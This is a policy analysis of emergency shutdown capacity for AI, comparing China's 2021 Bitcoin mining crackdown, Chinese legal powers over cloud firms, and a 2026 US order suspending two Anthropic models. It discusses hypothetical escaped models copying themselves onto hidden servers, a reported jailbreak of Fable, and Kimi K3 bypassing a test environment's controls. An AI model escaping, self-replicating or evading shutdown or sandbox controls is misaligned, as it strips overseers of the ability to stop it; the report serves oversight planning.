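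Before any national crackdown, China's share of Bitcoin mining had fallen from its September 2019 level of 75.5 percent. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) reports a share of 34.3 percent in June 2021, zero in July and August, and 22.3 percent in September.

Most of the Chinese machines did stop in June. Rauchs (2021) reports in *Geographic shift* that the world's total hashrate fell by 38 percent that month, roughly China's share before the crackdown. Analysts estimate the total from how often miners worldwide complete a new batch of transactions, so hiding a machine's location cannot distort it. The total had almost fully recovered by December, partly because miners had moved machines abroad.

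The zero for July and August is much less reliable, because the country shares depend on where miners appear to be. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a mining pool can look up the country of each internet address that its miners connect from. Three or four pools, which together handled between 32 and 38 percent of the world's hashrate, added up their miners by country and sent the totals to the Centre. Its researchers then assumed that the rest of the world's miners were distributed in the same way.

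Miners can defeat this method with a virtual private network or another relay that makes a machine in Sichuan appear to be in Germany. Normally this is against their interest, because the longer route delays their results and costs them money. But after June 2021, revealing their real location could get Chinese miners disconnected. In the August data, Ireland and Germany together accounted for 9 percent of world mining, although the researchers knew of little or no mining in either country.

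The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance itself doubted, in *Bitcoin mining* (2022), that so much mining could have returned within a month. In its view, many miners had more likely kept working behind foreign addresses and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

Their numbers support this. The published shares imply a world total of about 121 exahashes per second in August, with none in China, and 137 in September, with 30 in China. Mining outside China would have shrunk from 121 to about 106 in a month, even though Chinese machines were arriving abroad and the world total was rising. If mining elsewhere did not shrink, at least 15 of the exahashes attributed to other countries in August must have been in China. That is about a fifth of the 71 exahashes that *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) gives for China in May. The estimate is rough because it depends on a sample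 of about a third of the network.

According to the same data, Chinese mining was at about 40 exahashes by January 2022, or 56 percent of its May 2021 level. Two months earlier, an anonymous industry insider had told Global Times that at least 80 to 90 percent of China's capacity had closed or moved abroad (*China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining to achieve carbon neutrality*). Some miners may have installed new machines in the meantime, but the insider's figure was probably too high.

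The Cambridge country series ends in January 2022, so later estimates come from the industry. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Hashrate Index, a mining data service, ranked China third with about 14 percent of the world total. The research firm CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 percent. The world's miners had by then passed 1,000 exahashes per second, so even 14 percent was about twice the computing power China had before the ban, though newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity. *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) cites a Hashrate Index figure of 65.6 percent for the top three countries together in the second quarter of 2026, which means China's share was at most 22 percent if it was still third.

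### Which of these delays an AI emergency would allow

The local orders in June came 19 to 28 days after the central signal. Liu He's committee had set no deadline and left the provinces to work out what it wanted, so the four weeks in Sichuan are better evidence of how provinces respond to a hint than of how fast China can act. An AI emergency would not allow that much time, but Beijing would not need it, because the State Council could give State Grid a direct order.

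Mines in Zhundong were disconnected within hours of the local order, if the park met its deadline, and the listed mines in Sichuan within about two days. An emergency halt has to work about this fast, though two days could still be too long for a model that copies itself every few hours. The grid company could probably have acted sooner, because it already had the list and cutting off a known customer takes little time. But a mine usually stops as soon as its grid power fails, whereas backup power can keep a large AI data center running for many hours.

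Reported mining returned about ten weeks after the Sichuan power cuts. A pause of that length in AI compute would give investigators time to look for dormant copies of an escaped model before anyone restored service. The machines that never stopped are the bigger problem, because an escaped model might need only one hidden server to survive, whereas energy planners could tolerate a fifth of China's mines running in secret.

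### How AI data centers differ from mines

Regulators wanted the mines closed. The September notice described mining as contributing little to the economy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), and local governments' energy-saving assessments would depend partly on keeping new mines out. The closures also disrupted few customers, because miners elsewhere kept processing Bitcoin transactions when Sichuan's mines shut down. A hospital or bank whose software runs in a particular data center, however, may have no immediate substitute.

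AI data centers have government support that cryptocurrency mines lacked. Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it's for real)* reported that new data centers were to compensate provinces for the revenue they lost from mining. Chongqing's city government issued a plan in June 2026 to have 100 EFLOPS of AI computing available for scheduling by 2027 and more than 10,000 companies using computing power. Local officials who have to meet such targets would be slower to shut down data centers than mines, and would ask for exemptions sooner.

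Electricity records would also be less useful, because officials cannot use them to identify which model a data center is running. The September notice already required officials to distinguish mines from cloud computing and big-data businesses, and halting one AI model would require a much finer distinction.

The private power lines that protected some mines have also become acceptable. Beijing forbade generators to supply mines through special lines, but the data center in Zhongwei gets solar power through such a line, though from a state company rather than the owner of a small private dam.

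Large AI projects are harder to hide than mines in one respect. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can scatter them across apartments and offices. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of processors with fast connections between them, usually in a few large buildings. Running a finished model takes far fewer processors, and a university server room might hold enough of them.

Officials in 2021 were also unlikely to be punished for closing too many mines or closing them too early, because Beijing wanted mining to end permanently. An official in Inner Mongolia who cut power to Alibaba's servers because of a false alarm might well be punished.

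## How Beijing directs private AI and cloud companies

Chinese officials closed Bitcoin mines by cutting their power, which they could do without the miners' cooperation. To stop one AI model and leave the rest of a data center running, they would need help from the staff of a private company such as Alibaba or Tencent. Chinese law gives officials several ways to demand that help, and they also have informal influence over company managers. In the best-known cases, companies complied quickly with narrow requests, but none of those cases involved stopping a whole data center or an AI system that resisted shutdown.

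### Legal powers over companies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, would probably coordinate the response. It is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. The industry ministry licenses carriers and cloud companies, and the police and state security agencies have their own powers.

| Legal basis | Who can act | What they can require | Who must comply |
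|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 60 | State Council, by decision or approval | Temporary limits on network communications in a given area | Network operators in the area |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 58 | Departments at provincial level or above | A meeting with the company's head, then corrections | Any network operator |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 57 | Authorities handling an incident | Technical and other measures to keep harm from spreading | Any network operator |
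| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Police and state security agencies | Technical help with investigations | Any network operator |
| Emergency Response Law | The government in charge of the response | A halt to business activities that could make the harm worse | Businesses involved |
| Generative AI rules (2023) | CAC and other regulators | Suspension of a service | Providers that serve the public |
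| Human-like services rules (2026) | CAC and four other agencies | An end to a service | Providers of AI companions and similar products |
| Opinions on AI agents (2026) | CAC and the regulator of each industry | Filing, testing and recalls | Agents in sensitive sectors |

A network operator is anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services over one, so the term covers cloud companies and AI developers as well as carriers. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, renumbered its articles. It made penalties more specific but left operators' obligations unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

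Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law allows the state to cut off a region's communications, as happened in Xinjiang before the law existed. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the article permits "temporary measures such as restrictions on network communications" in specified regions. "Such as" leaves room for other measures, but the article applies to regions and does not mention individual companies or models.

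To stop a single model, officials would more likely rely on Article 57. Suspending an account or shutting down a server would count as a technical measure to keep harm from spreading, although the article mentions neither. Under Article 30, the police could also demand that a cloud company help trace the account. Operators must keep network logs for at least six months, and investigators could use these to look for copies the model had set up earlier.

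The fines for disobeying are small. A company that fails to carry out its emergency plan and refuses to correct this faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. For exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions, the maximum is 10 million yuan, about five minutes of Alibaba's revenue. If large companies obey such orders, they do so mostly because they depend on the government for licenses and permission to grow.

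The broadest power comes from the Emergency Response Law, a general law that China passed in 2007 and revised in 2024. Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law applies it to cybersecurity incidents that turn into wider emergencies. Under the Emergency Response Law, a government dealing with an accident can suspend production and business activities that could make the harm worse. In a public-security incident, such as a riot or terrorist attack, it can also take control of equipment and the electricity supply in the affected area. A government could therefore order a private data center to stop without an AI-specific law if it first classified the event as an emergency.

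### How soon officials would know

Beijing can order a company to respond to an incident only after the incident is reported, and China has had strict reporting deadlines since November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), operators of critical information infrastructure, such as telecom and energy networks, must report a serious incident within one hour. If the incident is major, the authorities who receive the report must alert national authorities within 30 minutes. Other operators have four hours to notify the provincial cyberspace office, which then has one hour to notify the CAC.

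News of an escaped model could therefore take an hour and a half to reach Beijing from a critical operator and five hours from any other company, even if everyone met the deadlines. The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. A model that copies itself every six hours could have a second copy running soon after the CAC first heard of it.

The company can report an incident before it understands what is happening. In China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the first report needs only basic facts, including the affected systems, when and where the incident began, and what the company has done about it. The company can add the likely cause and how the incident is expected to develop within 24 hours.

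The thresholds for reporting may be a bigger problem than the deadlines. An incident generally has to be reported if, for example, it stops critical infrastructure completely for more than ten minutes, exposes the personal information of more than a million people, or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. An escaped model that quietly rented servers might do none of these at first. The rules also cover other significant threats to national security, but an engineer who noticed a strange program would have to decide that it posed such a threat.

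### AI in the national emergency plan

In February 2025, the Party leadership and the State Council issued a new national emergency plan. The text released by Xinhua includes AI safety in a long list of things that officials should monitor, along with the weather, infectious diseases and unusual financial activity. But it does not include AI among the emergencies it defines, and it assigns no agency to lead the response to an AI incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) interprets the plan as putting AI incidents in the same class as natural disasters, which goes further than the released text.

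An AI emergency would still probably fall under the plan, because the plan counts cybersecurity incidents as accidents and puts the CAC in charge of coordinating the response. Officials are to report an incident immediately if it might become a major one, whatever its current grade, and to raise the response level decisively for unlikely but extremely dangerous events. They may also requisition private property as emergency supplies.

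The chain of command depends on where the model is running. Even in the most serious incidents, the province where the incident began normally takes charge at first. If it involves several provinces, they can respond jointly or the authority above them can take over. If a copy were running in one data center in Inner Mongolia, the regional Party committee and government would therefore take charge first. The Party leadership and the State Council can set up a national command that includes the military, and they probably would once they understood what had escaped. Until then, a regional official might have to decide whether to interrupt services for companies all over China.

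### The 2026 rules on agents and human-like services

China's newer AI rules are more specific, but they cover less of what an emergency halt would need. On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the planning agency NDRC and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presented them as part of a drive to spread AI through the economy, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* has a full translation. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant regulator are to decide where companies may use agents, and can impose registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the guidelines rely mostly on companies to assess themselves.

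The guidelines also call for tools that detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and for research into a registry recording who developed each agent and how it was deployed. The registry could help officials find the company responsible for a misbehaving product, but it would be less useful against an escaped agent, which could start new copies without registering them.

Rules that took effect on July 15, 2026 place a more direct duty to stop on providers of AI companions and other services that offer ongoing emotional interaction. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Regulators can summon the company's head, and can order the service ended if the company refuses to make corrections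 or the case is serious. App stores must check that these services have completed safety assessments and can remove those that break the rules.

But work assistants and scientific research tools are exempt, so these rules would not apply to the coding agent that seems most likely to escape. The 2023 rules on generative AI cover more kinds of model, but they too apply only to services offered to the public. Neither set of rules would cover a company testing a model internally, so officials would have to use the Cybersecurity Law or the Emergency Response Law.

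### Summonses and registration

Officials often get what they want without a formal order. Regulators usually summon executives to a meeting, called a *yuetan*, and tell them what to fix. Article 58 makes this an official power, but regulators used it long before. On November 2, 2020, four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and two executives of its payments affiliate, Ant Group. Ant was three days away from what would have been the largest stock offering in history. The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, and Ant spent years restructuring.

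Licenses also give regulators leverage. A cloud company needs a telecom license from the industry ministry, and officials in Inner Mongolia have proposed revoking such licenses over cryptocurrency mining. Developers must register AI models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. The CAC had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025. Registration gives it a contact at every major developer and a way to punish one that ignores a call.

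Registration has mainly changed which topics companies let their chatbots discuss. Research that Zhang and colleagues review finds that China's AI rules focus on content safety, and that the government puts information control first when it ranks risks. Developers have therefore had a lot of practice blocking forbidden answers at short notice, but much less practice stopping a model running on another company's servers.

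### Party committees and golden shares

The Communist Party also has organizations inside private firms. Its rules call for one wherever at least three Party members work, and at the end of 2017 it reported having them in 73 percent of private companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have Party committees. Unlike the Party groups in the state-owned carriers, committees in private firms usually have no formal say in major decisions, and many spend much of their time on study sessions and social events.

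The legal scholars Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt studied how listed companies responded when the Party pushed them to write its role into their charters. State-owned firms widely did so between 2015 and 2018, but only a small minority of private firms did. This suggests that private owners have kept some distance from the Party where the law allowed it. But in earlier work, Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to state control in China, because large private firms also depend on the state's favor to grow.

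In an emergency, a company's Party committee might be most useful for confirming that an order is real. A manager who gets a call from an unknown official could check with the Party secretary, who has separate contacts in the Party. That could save time, though there is no public evidence that any company has such a procedure.

A golden share is a small state shareholding that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023.

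These stakes give officials a say in companies that distribute news and video. It is hard to separate their effect from that of regulators, who already watched those companies closely. The stakes would probably matter little in an emergency halt, because Alibaba's golden share is in its media business, while its data centers belong to its cloud business, and a board seat is too slow for an emergency that lasts hours.

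### Chatbots during the 2025 college entrance exam

During China's college entrance exam, from June 7 to 10, 2025, several of the country's most popular chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs of test papers. They included Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot AI's Kimi. More than 13 million students had registered for the exam. Users found out about the restriction when the apps refused their requests, and some of the refusals cited the fairness of the exam.

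Competing companies disabled the same function at the same time, and none seems to have tried to win customers by leaving it on. They did not say whether they had received an order, an informal request or neither. Officials would have found the restriction easy to coordinate, because the exam dates are public months ahead and each company only had to change its own software. It also caused little disruption, since it lasted four days and the rest of each service stayed online.

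The exam is good evidence that Beijing can get the main developers to restrict their own services. If a model escaped, those restrictions would cut off ordinary customers but would not stop a copy running on rented servers.

### The removal of Didi's app in 2021

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, had about 377 million users in the country when it listed its shares in New York on June 30, 2021. Regulators had reportedly urged Didi to wait until it had reviewed its data security. On July 2, the CAC opened an investigation and barred Didi from registering new users. Two days later, it ordered app stores to remove the main app, accusing Didi of illegally collecting personal data. The app disappeared from Chinese stores within about a day. On July 9, the CAC ordered the removal of 25 more Didi apps.

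Didi could do little to resist because the CAC sent its order to the app stores, and a handful of companies, including Apple and Huawei, control how most people in China install software. Data centers have no equivalent gatekeeper, except perhaps the carriers and grid companies, whose measures are much less precise.

The CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan in July 2022. The company also left the New York Stock Exchange and could not register new users again until January 2023. But the CAC did not shut down the service. People who already had the app kept using it throughout, and Didi's servers continued to match them with drivers.

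### The 2025 instructions on foreign chips

The case closest to AI compute involves the H20, a processor Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Over the following weeks, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Alibaba, ByteDance and others still wanted Nvidia's chips, which were faster or easier to use than Chinese ones.

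In September 2025, the CAC ordered large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, according to *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) by FDD, a Washington research institute that favors tighter export controls. A second order, which FDD dates to November 5, barred state-funded data centers less than 30 percent complete from acquiring foreign chips. Officials would decide case by case whether projects further along could keep theirs.

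Compliance seems to have been high, at least for open purchases. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. But American export controls had already blocked the best chips, so the fall does not reflect compliance with Beijing alone.

Unlike the exam, the instructions show that Beijing can make private firms give up something valuable. But they took more than three months to go from a summons to a ban, and they mostly covered future purchases. FDD notes that the November rule gave no guidelines for data centers already in operation. An emergency order to Alibaba would be far more disruptive because it would have to interrupt paying customers' work in progress.

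### How companies and local officials delay

The political scientist Blake Miller studied leaked internal records from Sina Weibo, a social media company, and found that it disobeyed at least a sixth of the government's censorship directives because it feared losing users if it censored more strictly than its competitors. Chinese internet companies get more orders about censorship than about anything else, and have the most experience in following them.

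Didi had a similar history. It went ahead with its New York listing despite regulators' reported warnings. For years it had also used many drivers and cars without the permits that national rules had required since 2016, and enforcement varied from city to city.

Local governments do not always wait for Beijing either. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can run on their own computer, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators then restricted its use in state companies and government agencies over data security. The national cybersecurity response team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or production data. Regulators acted fast once they were worried, but some of the officials who would have to enforce a ban were already using it.

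Voluntary safety promises have had less effect than orders. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, reports in *AI Safety in China #19* that 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI safety commitments. But only three of the 13 Chinese developers Concordia surveyed had published the results of their risk evaluations. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, three Chinese companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had.

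The agencies have competing goals. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that the Chinese government is a policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of AI, and that these roles create tensions. For example, the CAC might want a large cloud company to stop a service, while the NDRC and a provincial government might want to protect the industry. In Zhang's account of earlier campaigns against technology companies, regulators were lenient for years, then cracked down suddenly once the top leadership became concerned.

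That pattern would help in an emergency that Xi had already recognized, because a company executive would see little to gain by stalling. Delay is a greater risk in the first hours, when a provincial regulator has an ambiguous report and no instructions from Beijing. A cloud company could then reasonably ask for proof, a written order or time to move its customers. Private firms are probably more likely to lose time waiting for a clear order from the top than to defy one.

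### What Chinese officials mean by loss of control

Since September 2024, Chinese policy documents have raised the possibility that AI could escape human control. An AI safety framework issued that month under the CAC's guidance warned that future systems might obtain outside resources, copy themselves and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the CAC's website linked that principle to threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

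Top leaders use similar language. Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, he said AI should "always remain under human control".

In rules for companies, "loss of control" often means something less dramatic. The CAC's official explanation of the agent guidelines, which the newsletter Sinocism published in translation, lists "behavioral loss-of-control" alongside leaks of private data and actions the user did not authorize. The phrase seems to mean a product doing something its user did not want, such as OpenClaw deleting emails. Officials also describe AI danger as a foreign threat. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

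Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts doubt an agent could escape on its own. They say American scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can limit an agent's computing time, credit and access, or shut it down. This argument is reasonable for an agent on a well-run platform, but weaker if the agent can get around those limits. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The argument also assumes that the shutdown mechanism would work in an emergency.

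### Public plans and drills

In September 2025, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, issued an emergency guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks. It ranks their severity partly by the importance of the affected service and the size of the losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It covers preparation, monitoring, response and recovery, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Because the guide is meant for companies running AI services, it has less bearing on a copy of a model that has left its developer's systems.

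Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped. They suggest that officials and compute providers watch data centers for rogue models copying themselves, and that providers cut off hardware access for any they find. They also recommend that companies and agencies hold regular exercises based on past incidents.

Chinese law provides a basis for such exercises. The CAC must organize regular cybersecurity drills, operators of critical infrastructure must hold their own, and officials who neglect the drills in the national emergency plan can be punished. Since 2016, the police have also run annual exercises in which hackers attack real Chinese networks and the operators defend them. None of these requirements mentions finding an escaped model among thousands of customers' jobs and stopping every copy before it moves, as a cloud company would have to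 do.

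## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made an AI developer withdraw a leading model that customers were already using, which did not happen in any of the Chinese cases. On Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting foreigners' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that evening the company had switched both off for everyone.

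Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had released both on Tuesday of that week. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

### From a warning to a shutdown

The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that bypassed its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day.

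The hours that followed are unusually well documented. In the table below, entries up to the 1 p.m. call come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and the time of the letter comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The last two entries come from service notices recorded in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

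| Eastern time, June 12 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended both models |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion, which makes note-taking software, posts that it has disabled Fable in its product |

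Anthropic therefore needed at most three and a half hours to carry out the order. But almost eight hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the suspension notice, because officials first tried to get the company to act voluntarily.

Anthropic also had to involve the cloud companies that resell its models. Amazon's cloud division told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for software of their own that still sent requests to the models.

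The shutdown was faster and more complete than China's action against Didi in 2021, which left existing users with a working service. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost it within hours, while Anthropic's other models stayed online. The government did not need to own a carrier, a power company or a data center. But the order did not shut down any computers, and the processors that had been running Fable were probably soon running something else.

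### How an order about foreigners affected everyone

Perez found no US rule specific to AI that lets an official halt a running system. The Commerce Department instead used export law, which covers technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Foreign persons are people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and companies incorporated abroad.

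The department can impose such a control on a single company by notifying it in an "is informed" letter that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The government had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

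The letter to Anthropic required the company to get a license before providing either model to any destination worldwide or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the letter also threatened criminal charges.

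The order did not prohibit Anthropic from serving Americans. The company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have complied and kept the service running for most Americans. Export law is therefore an unreliable way to shut down a model inside the United States, even though it worked in June.

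The legal basis is also uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a power to set interim controls on technology essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The order also covered Canadians, so the rule about military intelligence services is a strange basis for it.

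The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

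Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access to a model might amount to a gradual release of its technology, because a rival developer can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the export rules exclude a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though an expert can sometimes work back from it to the original source code. It is therefore hard to see why access to a model should count as a controlled release just because a rival could copy the model through its answers.

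Rozenshtein considers the government's legal theory at least plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. The Harvard essay objects that the letter targeted the models and did not mention particular answers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

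The government could issue the order quickly partly because few people had to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review license applications. Skipping their review saves time in an emergency but removes a chance to catch a mistake.

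### Whether the danger justified the order

The letter gave no details of the security concern, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from officials speaking to reporters. One told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the jailbreak had alarmed the administration, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. The security of government systems is a separate concern from the jailbreak, because better safeguards on Fable would fix the jailbreak but would not make those systems more secure.

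David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that White House officials called the controls a last resort. Kessler later denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself.

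Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities Fable found were minor and already known. After testing the technique for two weeks, the company reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

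Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named widely available models, so outsiders could check the claim. A coalition of leading cybersecurity experts made the same argument, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was a weak reason for an emergency order. The broader worry about Mythos is harder to judge. Anthropic describes the model as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other.

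The company also objected to how the government had acted. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, because no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, which made it easier to suspect that the order was a punishment.

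Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised similar concerns on June 18. They asked the department, among other things, what evidence it had, what would persuade it to lift the controls and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A company told to halt during a real emergency would also need those answers to know what to fix.

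### What Anthropic agreed to

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it allowed more than a hundred companies and some government agencies to use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter that day said Anthropic had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining controls ended on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day, after Notion's customers had been without it for almost 19 days.

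In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

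Anthropic also published four commitments on the day the controls ended:

- It will give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
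- It will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The company described these four as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear which the government had demanded. None is a promise to withdraw a model on request, which officials had wanted on June 12.

### What a harder case would involve

Anthropic turned down a request but obeyed an order, though it publicly disagreed with it. Another developer might keep its service running and ask a judge to block the order. The doubts about export law would give it a serious argument. Officials could then turn to the cloud companies that host the model. Those companies might cooperate, as Amazon did when Anthropic asked it to, but they would be acting against a large customer and might want a court ruling first.

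A letter to the developer would also not stop a copy running on somebody else's servers. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, though he argues that export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. If a model had escaped, the Commerce Department could write to the cloud company hosting it, but only after investigators had identified the company. The June order had a similar gap even without an escape. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and a letter to Anthropic had no effect on it.

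The order also did not stop Anthropic from using the models internally. It barred the company's foreign employees, who might have been among those best placed to fix the problem, but American employees could keep using the models. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told Axios that people could misuse unreleased models inside a company, or that the models could leak to adversaries (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026). She would prefer regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter. An AI system could escape during internal testing, when there is no public service to suspend.

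### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI was the next company to restrict a model, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had not planned any restriction and paused the release at the White House's request, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which cites Politico. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and said government vetting of who gets access should not become the long-term norm.

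Delaying a launch is much easier than withdrawing a model that people already use, so the GPT-5.6 case is weak evidence of how fast a shutdown could be. It does suggest that the Anthropic order changed companies' behavior. Two weeks earlier, officials had asked Anthropic to act voluntarily and failed. With OpenAI, a request was enough, probably in part because the company had seen what could follow a refusal. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took the restriction on GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government was not singling out Anthropic.

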